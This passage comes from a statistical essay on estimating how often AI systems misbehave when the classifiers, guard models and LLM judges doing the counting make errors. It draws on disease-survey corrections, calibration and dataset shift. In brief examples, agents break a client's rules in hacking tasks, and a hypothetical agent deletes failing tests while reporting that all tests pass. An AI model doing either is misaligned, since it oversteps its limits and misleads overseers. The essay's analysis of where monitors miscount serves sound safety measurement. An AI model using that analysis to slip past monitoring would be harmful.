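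Pinterest therefore writes its labeling prompts to minimize false positives, subject to a minimum recall. When measured prevalence rises suddenly, staff check it by rerunning the labeling on the same items and sending the positives that most affect the estimate to policy experts. Dobi and colleagues add that most of these false positives are close to what the policy forbids, so an inflated figure can still reflect a worse experience for users, even though it doesn't measure violations of the written policy.

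The flag rate q does limit how high the false positive rate f and the prevalence θ can be. It is a weighted average of r and f, so if the classifier is better than chance, f cannot exceed q. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applies this argument to mass testing in Slovakia. Even if every positive result in a county were false, the false positive rate there would be no higher than the share of people who tested positive, so the county with the lowest share gives the tightest limit. Similarly, if a company's classifier flags 0.05% of a week's traffic, f was at most 0.05% that week, apart from chance variation. Since q is also at least rθ, the prevalence is at most q/r. In the running example that limit is 1.21%, twelve times the true prevalence.

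### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Someone who knows r and f can do better than a limit. Writing the flag rate as q = f + (r − f)θ and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − f)/(r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. The numerator is the observed flag rate minus the flag rate expected if nothing misbehaved. The denominator is how much the flag rate would rise if prevalence went from 0 to 100%. In the running example, the correction gives (1.089% − 1%)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence.

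But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the company believes that f is 0.9% instead of 1.0%, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.21%. If it believes that f is 1.1%, the estimate is −0.01%. An error in recall changes the estimate much less, because r appears only in the denominator. The company would have to believe that recall was about 45% instead of 90% to double the estimate.

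Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as in *SARS-CoV-2 epidemiological trend before vaccination era*, an antibody survey in southern Italy. This is reasonable for a single published figure, since prevalence can't be negative. But if a company does it every month and then averages the months, the average will be too high, because the replacement raises some underestimates without lowering any overestimates.

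Measuring f precisely enough takes many labels. With m₀ labeled harmless items, the standard error of the measured f (its typical chance error) is √(f(1 − f)/m₀). If f is 1%, a standard error of 0.05 percentage points requires about 40,000 labeled harmless items.

The correction's variance shows how the errors combine. Lee and colleagues and Dobi and colleagues both use a standard approximation called the delta method, which treats the formula as a straight line near the estimate:

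Var(θ̂) ≈ [Var(q̂) + (1 − θ)² Var(f̂) + θ² Var(r̂)] / (r − f)²

The hats mark estimates. For rare behavior, (1 − θ)² is almost 1 and θ² is tiny, so the formula gives nearly full weight to uncertainty in f and very little to uncertainty in r. With a million screened transcripts, 40,000 labeled harmless ones and only 100 labeled true cases, uncertainty in f contributes about 95% of the variance. Under this formula, a team with a fixed number of labels would minimize the variance by using about 330 harmless examples for each true case.

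The standard error of the prevalence is about 0.057 percentage points, so a 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.01% to 0.21%. Even with 40,000 labels, the company can't conclude that any misbehavior occurred. If it treated its measured r and f as exact, it would report an interval of 0.08% to 0.12%, which is too narrow because it leaves out the main source of error. Screening more traffic barely helps, since it only reduces the first term. To bring the standard error down to 0.02 percentage points, the company would need about 500,000 labeled harmless transcripts, half as many as it screened.

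Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally and keeps checking r and f. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction when the estimated f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the running example, f is far above that threshold, at more than nine tenths of the flag rate, but the correction is also least stable when f makes up so much of the flag rate.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

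This uncertainty was central to a dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, a Stanford research team tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. The true number of past infections mattered because a higher number would mean that a smaller share of infected people had died.

The team first relied on 371 samples known to lack the antibodies, 3 of which tested positive. This gives a false positive rate of 0.8%, but 3 errors in 371 are also compatible with a true rate above 2%, so all 50 positives in the survey could have been false. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues later reanalyzed the data in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) and obtained a corrected prevalence of 0.85%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2.06%. Two of them, Ioannidis and Bendavid, had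 worked on the survey.

Their method doesn't rely on the straight-line approximation. For each candidate prevalence, they look at many combinations of q, r and f that would produce it and are plausible given the data. They simulate the survey under each combination and keep the candidate if the real result would not be too surprising under at least one of them. The candidates they keep form the interval. In simulations with a true prevalence of 1.2%, 371 known negatives and a false positive rate of 0.4%, this interval contained the true prevalence 98% of the time. The delta method's nominal 95% interval did so only 89% of the time.

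*Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) gives a reason for such failures. In its analysis of the Santa Clara data, the probability distribution for prevalence has two peaks, one at zero. Either the test made few errors and about 1% of people had antibodies, or it made more errors and almost nobody did. An approximation around a single best estimate misses the second possibility.

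After criticism, the survey team gathered more samples, bringing the total to 3,324 known negatives with 16 false positives, a rate of about 0.5%. With these, the exact method gives an estimate of 1.24% and an interval of 0.68% to 1.87%, close to the 0.7% to 1.8% in the team's revision. The numbers of volunteers and positives had not changed, so the interval moved away from zero only because the team had better evidence about the false positive rate, f.

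The extra samples did not settle the matter, because they came from several sources. In *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman gave an interval of 0.3% to 2.4%. Most of the extra width came from the possibility that the test's error rates vary between laboratories. If they do, thousands of samples from other laboratories leave some doubt about the rate in this one. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) similarly supports the narrower intervals only if the test's true false positive rate was near the measured 0.5%. Gelman's objection seems to apply to safety classifiers too. A benchmark with 100,000 harmless prompts measures f very precisely for those prompts, but they may differ from the harmless prompts a company's customers write.

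Cai and colleagues also argue that most of the few false positives collected during the pandemic were probably people who really had been infected. If so, the true f was lower than measured, and the prevalence was higher than estimated. Human reviewers of transcripts can also mistake true cases for false positives. If they miss every true case in a random sample, they will count all the classifier's flags in that sample as false. The measured f will then equal the flag rate, and the correction will give a prevalence of about zero, whatever the true prevalence is.

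Even a perfect correction for test errors would have given the prevalence only among the volunteers, not in the whole county. When the survey team weighted its volunteers to match the county's population, the estimate rose from 1.2% to 2.8%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, warn that such weighting can adjust for known differences between a sample and a population but, without strong further assumptions, cannot remove the bias that arises when people choose whether to take part.

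### Other ways to use the same labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses labeled items only to measure the classifier's errors. If the company drew those items at random from the traffic, the share labeled as misbehavior is also a direct estimate of how common misbehavior is, which the correction does not use.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a labeled sample to correct the classifier's flag rate. It takes the flag rate in all the traffic and subtracts the amount by which the flag rate in the sample exceeds the share of true cases there. If the classifier flags 1.1% of the sample and 0.1% of the sample are true cases, the method subtracts one percentage point from the overall flag rate. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the share of true cases in the sample and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the flag rates in the traffic and the sample. It chooses the multiple that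 minimizes the variance of the estimate, so a poor classifier gets little weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. It also proves that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best multiple has the smallest variance any well-behaved estimator can achieve from the flags and labels alone. If the company in the running example labels 40,000 transcripts drawn at random and has flags for a million others, the paper's variance formulas give the following standard errors.

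| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.057 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.051 |
| Labeled sample alone, ignoring the classifier | 0.016 |
| PPI++ | 0.015 |

The company would get a much better estimate from the labeled sample alone than from correcting the classifier's flag rate. Even the best method of adding the classifier's flags to the labeled sample reduces the estimate's standard error by only about 4%, because so few flags are true cases that a flag adds little information about the total. The classifier is much more useful when the behavior is common. If half of the transcripts were true cases and the classifier caught 90% of them while flagging 10% of the harmless ones, PPI++ would cut the standard error by 38%.

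An advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the labeled set doesn't need the same share of true cases as the traffic, so a company can use a test set that is half misbehavior. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when these shares differ, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. However, the correction works only if r and f are the same in the labeled set and the traffic.

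With few labels, the measured r and f can be so far off that the correction gives absurd results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates r, f and the prevalence together, and restricts r and f to ranges that the labeled data support. This adds some bias but reduces noise. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. A version that first groups items by the LLM judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. These gains are useful but small compared with the uncertainty in the running example.

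### Error rates from another model

Often a company mainly wants to know whether misbehavior has increased or whether one model misbehaves more than another. If the classifier's true positive rate r and false positive rate f are the same in both measurements, the difference in prevalence is (q₂ − q₁)/(r − f), where q₁ and q₂ are the shares flagged. The uncertain f cancels out of the numerator. *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests* (2020) makes this point about disease surveys, where an error in the test's assumed accuracy shifts all the estimates together, so researchers can estimate differences in prevalence more accurately than prevalence itself.

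*Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada* estimated that 0.5% of people had antibodies in April 2020 and 1.5% in late May, assuming the test never gave false positives. Assuming a false positive rate of 0.4% and slightly higher recall, the estimates fell to 0.08% and 1.0%. The April estimate dropped by more than four fifths, but the rise between the two periods barely changed, from 1.0 to about 0.9 percentage points.

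For AI models, assuming that f stays the same is riskier. Suppose a company replaces its agent with a new one that misbehaves equally often but discusses security more, so f rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. The flag rate rises to 1.189%. If the company corrects that rate with the old f, it will report that misbehavior has doubled.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error of this kind when comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but an LLM judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' grades with a single set of error rates made the error larger. Gemma then appeared to be 33 points behind, and the 95% interval of 19 to 49 points did not include the true difference.

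This happened because the judge graded the two models' answers with very different accuracy. Its r − f was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by r − f, so a small value magnifies any error in the numerator. Halving r − f doubles the standard error if everything else stays the same. With separate error rates for each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, three times the true size.

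Fiedler recommends reporting r − f for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting any correction. This is a sensible check for LLM judges, but it isn't enough when the misbehavior is rare. In the running example, r − f is 0.89, close to the maximum of 1, but the correction is unusable because f is so close to q.

Error rates can also differ between two sets of transcripts from similar tasks. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 hacking tasks that they could complete only by breaking the client's rules. Handing in the secret code that a task asked for proved that an agent had broken them. If an agent didn't hand it in, an LLM judge read the transcript to check for violations. The judge's false positive rate was 34.6% on 100 earlier transcripts that five people had labeled, but 9.5% on 100 transcripts from the actual evaluation that an expert checked.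 Most of the judge's errors on the earlier set were on transcripts that the human labelers disagreed about.

Caldwell and colleagues used the second figure. For Claude Opus 4.8, the raw violation rate was 30.0% and the corrected rate was 22.6%, with an interval of roughly 9% to 37%. With the first figure, the corrected share of violations among the transcripts the judge read would have been negative for six of the eight models.

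The safest source for r and f is a random sample of the same traffic, weighted the same way as the published figure. Pinterest counts views in its published figure, so it weights its random sample by views. If its labeler makes more mistakes on widely seen posts, an f that counts every post equally would be too low for that figure.

Another solution is to check the flags. Cai and colleagues suggest giving everyone who tests positive a second, independent test. In the running example, reviewers would read the 10,890 flagged transcripts and, if they made no mistakes, confirm 900. That is 0.09% of all transcripts, only 10% below the true prevalence, because the check removes the false positives, leaving only the cases the classifier missed uncounted. But the estimate depends on careful reviewers, and if they wrongly confirmed 5% of the harmless flagged transcripts, it would rise to 0.14%.

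### When a judge reports nothing

Checking flags or correcting their number doesn't help if there are no flags. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, with an automated check that marks each test conversation as passed or failed. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring kinds of problem that human reviewers found, a recall of about 0.2. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, it marked none as failed, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

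When the check flags no conversations (q = 0), the Rogan–Gladen correction gives zero if the false positive rate f is zero and a negative number if f is higher, so it can't recover a true rate above zero. If the check had flagged 10% of conversations, with a recall of 0.2 and no false positives, the corrected rate would be 50%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent data, a zero from such a check cannot set even an upper limit on the true rate. This is slightly too strong if recall is known. If the check had caught each defective conversation with a probability of 0.2, finding zero failures in 100 conversations would make a defect rate above about 15% unlikely. But the recall of 0.2 was the share of the *kinds* of problem that the check caught, not the share of defective conversations, so it can't be used in this calculation.

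The developers' check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It ignored the LLM judge's assessment of quality. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes led to a failure. For defects of this kind, both r and f were zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and any prevalence fits the data.

Only labels from outside the check can fill this gap, and those are imperfect too. When two people independently read 80 of the agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 conversations flagged by both.

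## Does calibrating the scores make them countable?

Flagging discards most of the information in a score. With a threshold of 0.5, a transcript that scores 0.51 adds as much to the flag rate as one that scores 0.99, and one that scores 0.49 adds nothing. Calibration instead replaces each score with the probability that a transcript with that score is a true case, and the sum of these probabilities estimates the number of true cases.

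### Fitting a calibration curve

To calibrate a classifier, a team labels a sample of items and plots the share of true cases against the score. A curve fitted to these points, the *calibration curve*, turns any score into a probability. Wu and Resnick point out that the team can label more high-scoring items than a random draw would include, because the curve describes the share of true cases at each score separately. The team still has to choose randomly among items with the same score.

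The simplest way to fit the curve is *binning*. The team divides the scores into ranges and uses the share of true cases among the labeled items in each range as the probability for that range. This assumes almost nothing about the curve's shape, but every range needs enough labeled items. *Isotonic regression* also produces a stepped curve, but it requires that the probability never fall as the score rises, so it assumes that the classifier ranks items correctly on the whole.

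The other two common methods assume a shape for the curve that turns scores into probabilities, so they need fewer labels. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, use a version that takes the log-odds of the score (the logarithm of s/(1 − s)), multiplies them by one fitted number, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability. *Temperature scaling* only divides the log-odds by a fitted number T. With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.18, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. Temperature scaling thus assumes that the classifier is equally overconfident, or equally underconfident, on both sides of 0.5.

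When fitted to a random labeled sample, binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling all produce probabilities whose average over that sample equals its share of true cases. Temperature scaling doesn't, because it has no added constant to shift all the probabilities up or down. If a million harmless transcripts each score 0.01, their scores add up to an estimate of 10,000 true cases. Temperature scaling with T = 3 raises that estimate to about 178,000.

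### What the sum is worth

In the population from which the team drew its sample, the average calibrated probability equals the prevalence. For each score, the number of items times the share that are true cases gives the number of true cases, and adding these numbers over all scores gives the total. Here is an imaginary classifier on the million transcripts used earlier, 1,000 of which contain misbehavior.

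| Score range | Transcripts | Average score | Share of true cases | True cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 28.5% | 570 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 48,000 | 0.70 | 0.5% | 240 |
| Below 0.5 | 950,000 | 0.02 | 0.02% | 190 |

Adding up the raw scores gives an estimate of 54,500 true cases, a prevalence of 5.45%, while adding up the calibrated probabilities gives the correct count of 1,000, or 0.1%.

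The team would have to estimate the fourth column from labels, however, and the bottom row is very hard to get right. If the team labels 1,000 transcripts from each range, it will probably find no true cases in the lowest one. That result is compatible with a share of up to about 0.3%, or 2,850 true cases, which is nearly three times the real total. Platt scaling would assign these transcripts a probability based on the shape of its curve, but the team couldn't tell from 1,000 labels whether that probability was right.

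When misbehavior is more common, the method works well. Wu and Resnick simulated 20,000 items, 20% of them true cases, and labeled up to 2,000. Adding up the raw scores gave a prevalence estimate of 39.7% with a strong classifier and 35.4% with a weak one. After Platt scaling, the estimates were 20.4% and 19.7%.

But this is mostly due to the labels, since a random labeled sample is enough to estimate the prevalence without a classifier. Wu and Resnick conclude that for one population at one time, a classifier adds little beyond efficiency. It can help the team choose which items to label, so the same number of labels gives a narrower interval. In their simulation, the 95% interval was about 1 percentage point wide with the strong classifier and 3 points wide with the weak one.

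Calibration would be much more useful if a team could fit the curve once and reuse it on next month's traffic, or on another product, without new labels.

### Why a calibrated score doesn't travel

Suppose a team calibrates a classifier on a test set in which half the transcripts are true cases, then uses it on traffic in which 1% are. Only the prevalence has changed, so true cases and harmless transcripts each get the same mix of scores as they did in the test set.

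Let p₊ be the share of true cases that get a particular score, and p₋ the share of harmless items that get it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item with this score is a true case is θp₊ / (θp₊ + (1 − θ)p₋), the formula that Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, apply to scores grouped into bins. In terms of odds, it becomes

odds of a true case = θ/(1 − θ) × p₊/p₋

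The first factor, the prior odds, depends only on the prevalence. The second depends only on the classifier. When the prevalence moves from θ₀ to θ₁, the odds behind every score are therefore multiplied by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × [θ₁/(1 − θ₁)] / [θ₀/(1 − θ₀)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the half-positive test set, where the prior odds were 1 to 1. In the traffic the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%. The table gives the correct probability for three scores calibrated at a prevalence of 50%.

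| Score | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |

The top row covers items whose content gives no information about their class. Igiraneza and colleagues note that a probabilistic classifier gives such an item a score equal to the prevalence in its training data. A classifier trained on equal numbers of true cases and harmless items therefore scores it 0.5, which adds half a true case to the sum.

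The size of the resulting error follows from one more formula. Let D be the average score of true cases minus the average score of harmless items. If the scores were calibrated at prevalence θ₀, their average at the new prevalence is

average score = θ₀ + D(θ₁ − θ₀)

The estimate moves only a fraction D of the way from the old prevalence to the new one. For example, a classifier might give only scores of 0.9 and 0.1, both calibrated on the test set, where half the items are true cases. True cases then average 0.82 and harmless items 0.18, so D, the difference, is 0.64. In traffic with a prevalence of 1%, the average score would give an estimate of 18.6%.

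Wu and Resnick found the same pull in their simulations. They fitted a calibration curve where 20% of items were true cases and applied it where 60% were. The estimate was 52.6% with the strong classifier, about four fifths of the way from 20% to 60%, and 23.9% with the weak one, about a tenth of the way. If misbehavior in a company's traffic tripled like this, a company monitoring it with the weak classifier would report hardly any change.

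Correcting the scores is easy for anyone who knows the new prevalence. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough, reports that the precision of an unadjusted rule fell to 0.753 when the share of out-of-scope queries rose to 30%. In the same test, reweighting by the exact new shares restored precision to 0.935, though the system then covered only 45.5% of queries. But a team can't reweight this way when the prevalence is what it is trying to estimate. Methods that estimate the prevalence and correct the scores together rest on their own assumptions, which the next section examines.

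Calibration curves can also go out of date when the classifier changes. Wu and Resnick scored comments with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and found that from May 2022 it returned much lower scores for many comments, so they had to fit a second curve to the same labels. The curves also differed by platform. A comment scoring 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter/X. Activation probes have a similar problem when developers update the underlying model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that, for probes that predict a model's errors, further training of the model mostly shifted all the scores together, which preserved their ranking but not their calibration.

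### Small calibration errors and large miscounts

Researchers usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort a classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of items in it:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |share correct in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

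Here n_m is the number of items in bin m and N is the total. An error of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average.

When nearly all items score close to zero, this average can be small even though the high scores are badly wrong. The error is about 0.054 for the raw scores in the table of score ranges above, with each range treated as one bin. The transcripts that scored above 0.9 have a gap of 66.5 percentage points, but they make up only 0.2% of the traffic, so they add only 0.001 to the average. A classifier that gave every transcript a score of zero would find no misbehavior, but it would have a lower error, 0.001.

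Afrin and Shihab prove that the average score differs from the prevalence by no more than the calibration error, if that error compares each predicted probability with the true share of positives. With a calibration error of 0.054, an estimate based on the average score is therefore within 5.4 percentage points of the true prevalence. That is useful if half of all items are true cases. If only 0.1% are, the estimate can be more than fifty times too high, as it is in the example. To guarantee that the estimate is no more than double a prevalence of 0.1%, the calibration error must be at most 0.001.

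Published calibration figures often don't give this guarantee, because they compare the classifier's confidence in its *verdict* with how often the verdict is right. Suppose a classifier gives half of all items a score of 0.8 and the other half a score of 0.2, so it is 80% confident in every verdict. If 60% of its "unsafe" verdicts and all of its "safe" verdicts are right, it is correct 80% of the time and its calibration error is zero. Yet the scores average 0.5, while only 30% of the items are true cases. All the mistakes are false alarms, but the calibration error doesn't show this because it pools the "unsafe" verdicts with the "safe" ones.

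Two other measures directly compare each item's predicted probability of being a true case with its label. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between them, and *log loss* penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Afrin and Shihab treat these as their main measures, partly because a classifier that gives every item the same score can have a calibration error of zero. Both measures also need a baseline when the behavior is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, giving every item a score of 0.001 without running a classifier yields a Brier score of about 0.001, which looks excellent.

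### How well calibrated are safety classifiers?

Researchers have long found neural networks to be overconfident, and guard models are too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 for responses, and several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

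More recent guard models do somewhat better on average, but their errors still vary greatly between datasets. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets held out from its training. The table shows the calibration errors of five of the models.

| Guard model | Average | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.019 | 0.160 |
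| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.266 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.032 | 0.269 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.033 | 0.654 |

Qwen3Guard 8B ranked unsafe items best of the 13 models, as measured by average area under the precision-recall curve, but seven other models were better calibrated. One of the seven datasets contains only harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Nine of the 13 models had a larger calibration error on that dataset than their average across all seven. Most real traffic is also harmless, although much of it is less likely to confuse a classifier.

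Hu shows more directly how much calibration error depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items. On Hu's test set, which is half harmful, Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.368 overall, 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. In traffic where nearly everything is harmless, its error would be close to 0.730. OLMo-2-7B, which rarely flags anything, had a higher error on harmful items (0.310) than on harmless ones (0.063).

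Temperature scaling reduced the calibration errors of the six LLMs in Hu's study to between 0.035 and 0.118, and Hu suggests that it can give companies calibrated thresholds. But adding up the rescaled scores still wouldn't give a reliable count of misbehavior, because temperature scaling doesn't move any score across 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and all of those would keep scores above 0.5. If a company's harmless traffic resembled Hu's harmless items, the model's rescaled scores would give an estimated prevalence of at least 42% even if nobody had misbehaved.

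Temperature scaling also works less well on new datasets. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items from seven datasets and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one dataset and applied it to others. When the guard models classified responses, this reduced the average calibration error of eight models by at most 3.3 percentage points and increased that of the ninth, which had been the best calibrated, by about 3 points.

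A guard model's calibration can depend on which AI model wrote the text. In Liu and colleagues' tests on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), one guard's calibration error was 3 percentage points on responses from the LLM Qwen and 30 on responses from another LLM, Solar. Some sets of responses were small, so these figures are uncertain. Still, a company that replaces its chatbot has reason to recalibrate the classifier that monitors it.

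### LLM judges and confidence in words

Developers increasingly use general-purpose LLMs as judges, and often the only score available is the confidence the judge states in words or numbers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's API has never returned token probabilities and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges' confidence significantly exceeded their accuracy.

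Hsiao asked ten LLMs to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources and measured the calibration of their stated confidence. With a standard prompt, the calibration error averaged about 11 percentage points for both the five older models and the five newer ones. Warning the models that they had been overconfident and asking them to argue both sides first reduced this error for all ten.

| Judge | Standard prompt | With warning and debate |
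|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

Almost all the improvement in calibration came from the warning. The warning is a crude form of recalibration, since it would presumably worsen a judge's calibration on a task where the judge was not overconfident. The tasks concerned factual accuracy, so the figures are only indirect evidence about safety.

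In a test of agent safety, Messoudi and Mansar found that GPT-6-Luna ranked cases fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.842, but had a calibration error of 0.230. A smaller model they adapted with labeled examples did much better, with an area of 0.938 and an error of 0.059. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct, on 13 datasets held out from their training. These models also ranked verdicts well, but the smallest calibration error was 0.206.

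Afrin and Shihab ran the most direct test of whether a judge's calibration transfers between domains. In eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarization, they asked LLM judges for the probability that an answer was correct. They then fitted a calibration curve in one domain and applied it in another. The results below cover eight small judges and 448 transfers. "Made worse" is the share of transfers in which the Brier score rose.

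| Method | Calibration error | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.393 | – |
| Platt scaling from another domain | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from another domain | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new domain | 0.254 | 9% |

Platt scaling probably did worse because its added number, which makes the probabilities sum correctly in the old domain, carries that domain's share of correct answers into the new one. In a fifth of the fits, the curve was almost flat, so it gave nearly every answer the same probability regardless of the judge's score. Each domain had only 40 items, so the results for individual transfers are noisy, but the broad pattern held when Afrin and Shihab repeated the test with answers from a different model.

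Even with 16 labels from the new domain, the error was about 25 percentage points, far too large for counting anything rare. Without any new labels, no method can guarantee a good result. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary populations whose items all look the same and get the same score. A quarter of the items are positive in one population and three quarters in the other. Any method that uses only the unlabeled items must give the same probability for both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

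## What can be estimated after the data have changed?

Without new labels, a team can estimate the prevalence in new data only by assuming that something has stayed the same since it labeled its old sample. Researchers have developed dozens of methods for *quantification*, the task of estimating the share of each class in an unlabeled collection without having to classify every item correctly. Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021), in *LeQua@CLEF2022*, compare it to describing a haystack rather than finding a needle in it. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, credit George Forman with naming the task in 2005. Forman used technical support logs to estimate what kinds of help a customer service desk had to provide.

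A more accurate classifier can give a worse count. *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that gets 77% of 1,500 items right. It misses 170 of the 1,000 true cases and wrongly flags 170 other items, so its count of 1,000 is exactly right. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) describes one that recognizes 98% of roofs with solar panels and 97% of roofs without them. In a town where 100 of 1,000 houses have panels, it counts 125.

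The 77% classifier's estimate was right only because the items happened to be at its break-even prevalence. Once a method corrects for classification errors, a more accurate classifier makes the estimate less noisy. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, calculated the standard error of the best possible estimate from 100 unlabeled items, 20% of them true cases. The standard error is 20 percentage points for a classifier with an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, 5.7 points at 0.92 and 4.2 points at 0.998. Labeling all 100 items perfectly would still leave a standard error of 4 points, so improving an already accurate classifier reduces the error very little.

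### Three ways the data can change

In *prior probability shift*, the prevalence changes, but true cases and harmless items each look the way they did before. Suppose more of a chatbot's users attempt fraud, and they write the same kinds of messages as earlier fraudsters. The distribution of scores within each class stays the same, so the classifier's recall and false positive rate do too. The calibration curve changes, because the odds that an item with a given score is a true case rise with the prevalence.

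In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance that a given input is a true case stays the same. Suppose a bank starts offering the chatbot to its customers, who write much more about money transfers than the old users did. A given message is as likely to be attempted fraud as before, but a larger share of the messages are about transfers.

In *concept shift*, the relation between the input and the label changes. This happens when a company rewrites its definition of misbehavior, and it can happen when a new model misbehaves in a new way. Suppose the old agent wrote "all tests pass" only when they did, but its replacement also writes it after deleting the tests that failed. The same closing message now comes with a different chance of misbehavior. González and colleagues give the example of a virus that mutates and causes different symptoms.

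Wu and Resnick suggest using the direction of causation to judge which kind of shift is more plausible. A fraudster's intention causes the message, much as a disease causes symptoms, so prior probability shift is plausible. When people label a comment toxic, the words cause the judgment, so covariate shift is more plausible. A company may have both in one system, for example if it counts stolen accounts as well as messages that reviewers find threatening.

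Real changes often don't fit these definitions neatly. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of phishing messages and 50% of advertisements for fake shops, and the two are equally common, so its recall for fraud is 70%. If phishing grows until it makes up three quarters of all fraud, recall rises to 80%. The prevalence of fraud has changed, but this is not prior probability shift, because the mix of fraud has changed too. González and colleagues call this kind of change *local* covariate shift and say that it occurs naturally when ecologists count plankton in broad groups and only one species in a group multiplies.

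Covariate shift doesn't guarantee a stable calibration curve either. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.6 to both homework questions about computer security and requests to scan a named company's network. Attackers send 10% of the homework questions and 70% of the scan requests. If the two kinds are equally common, 40% of the messages with this score come from attackers. If homework questions fall to a fifth of these messages, that share rises to 58%, even though the rate within each kind hasn't changed. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that simplifying the inputs can destroy the stability that defines covariate shift, and a single score is an extreme simplification. A team that reuses its calibration curve therefore has to assume that the curve itself is stable, which is a stronger assumption than covariate shift.

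### Correcting the count or the average

The simplest method, *classify and count*, reports the flag rate as the prevalence, so it is right only at the break-even point.

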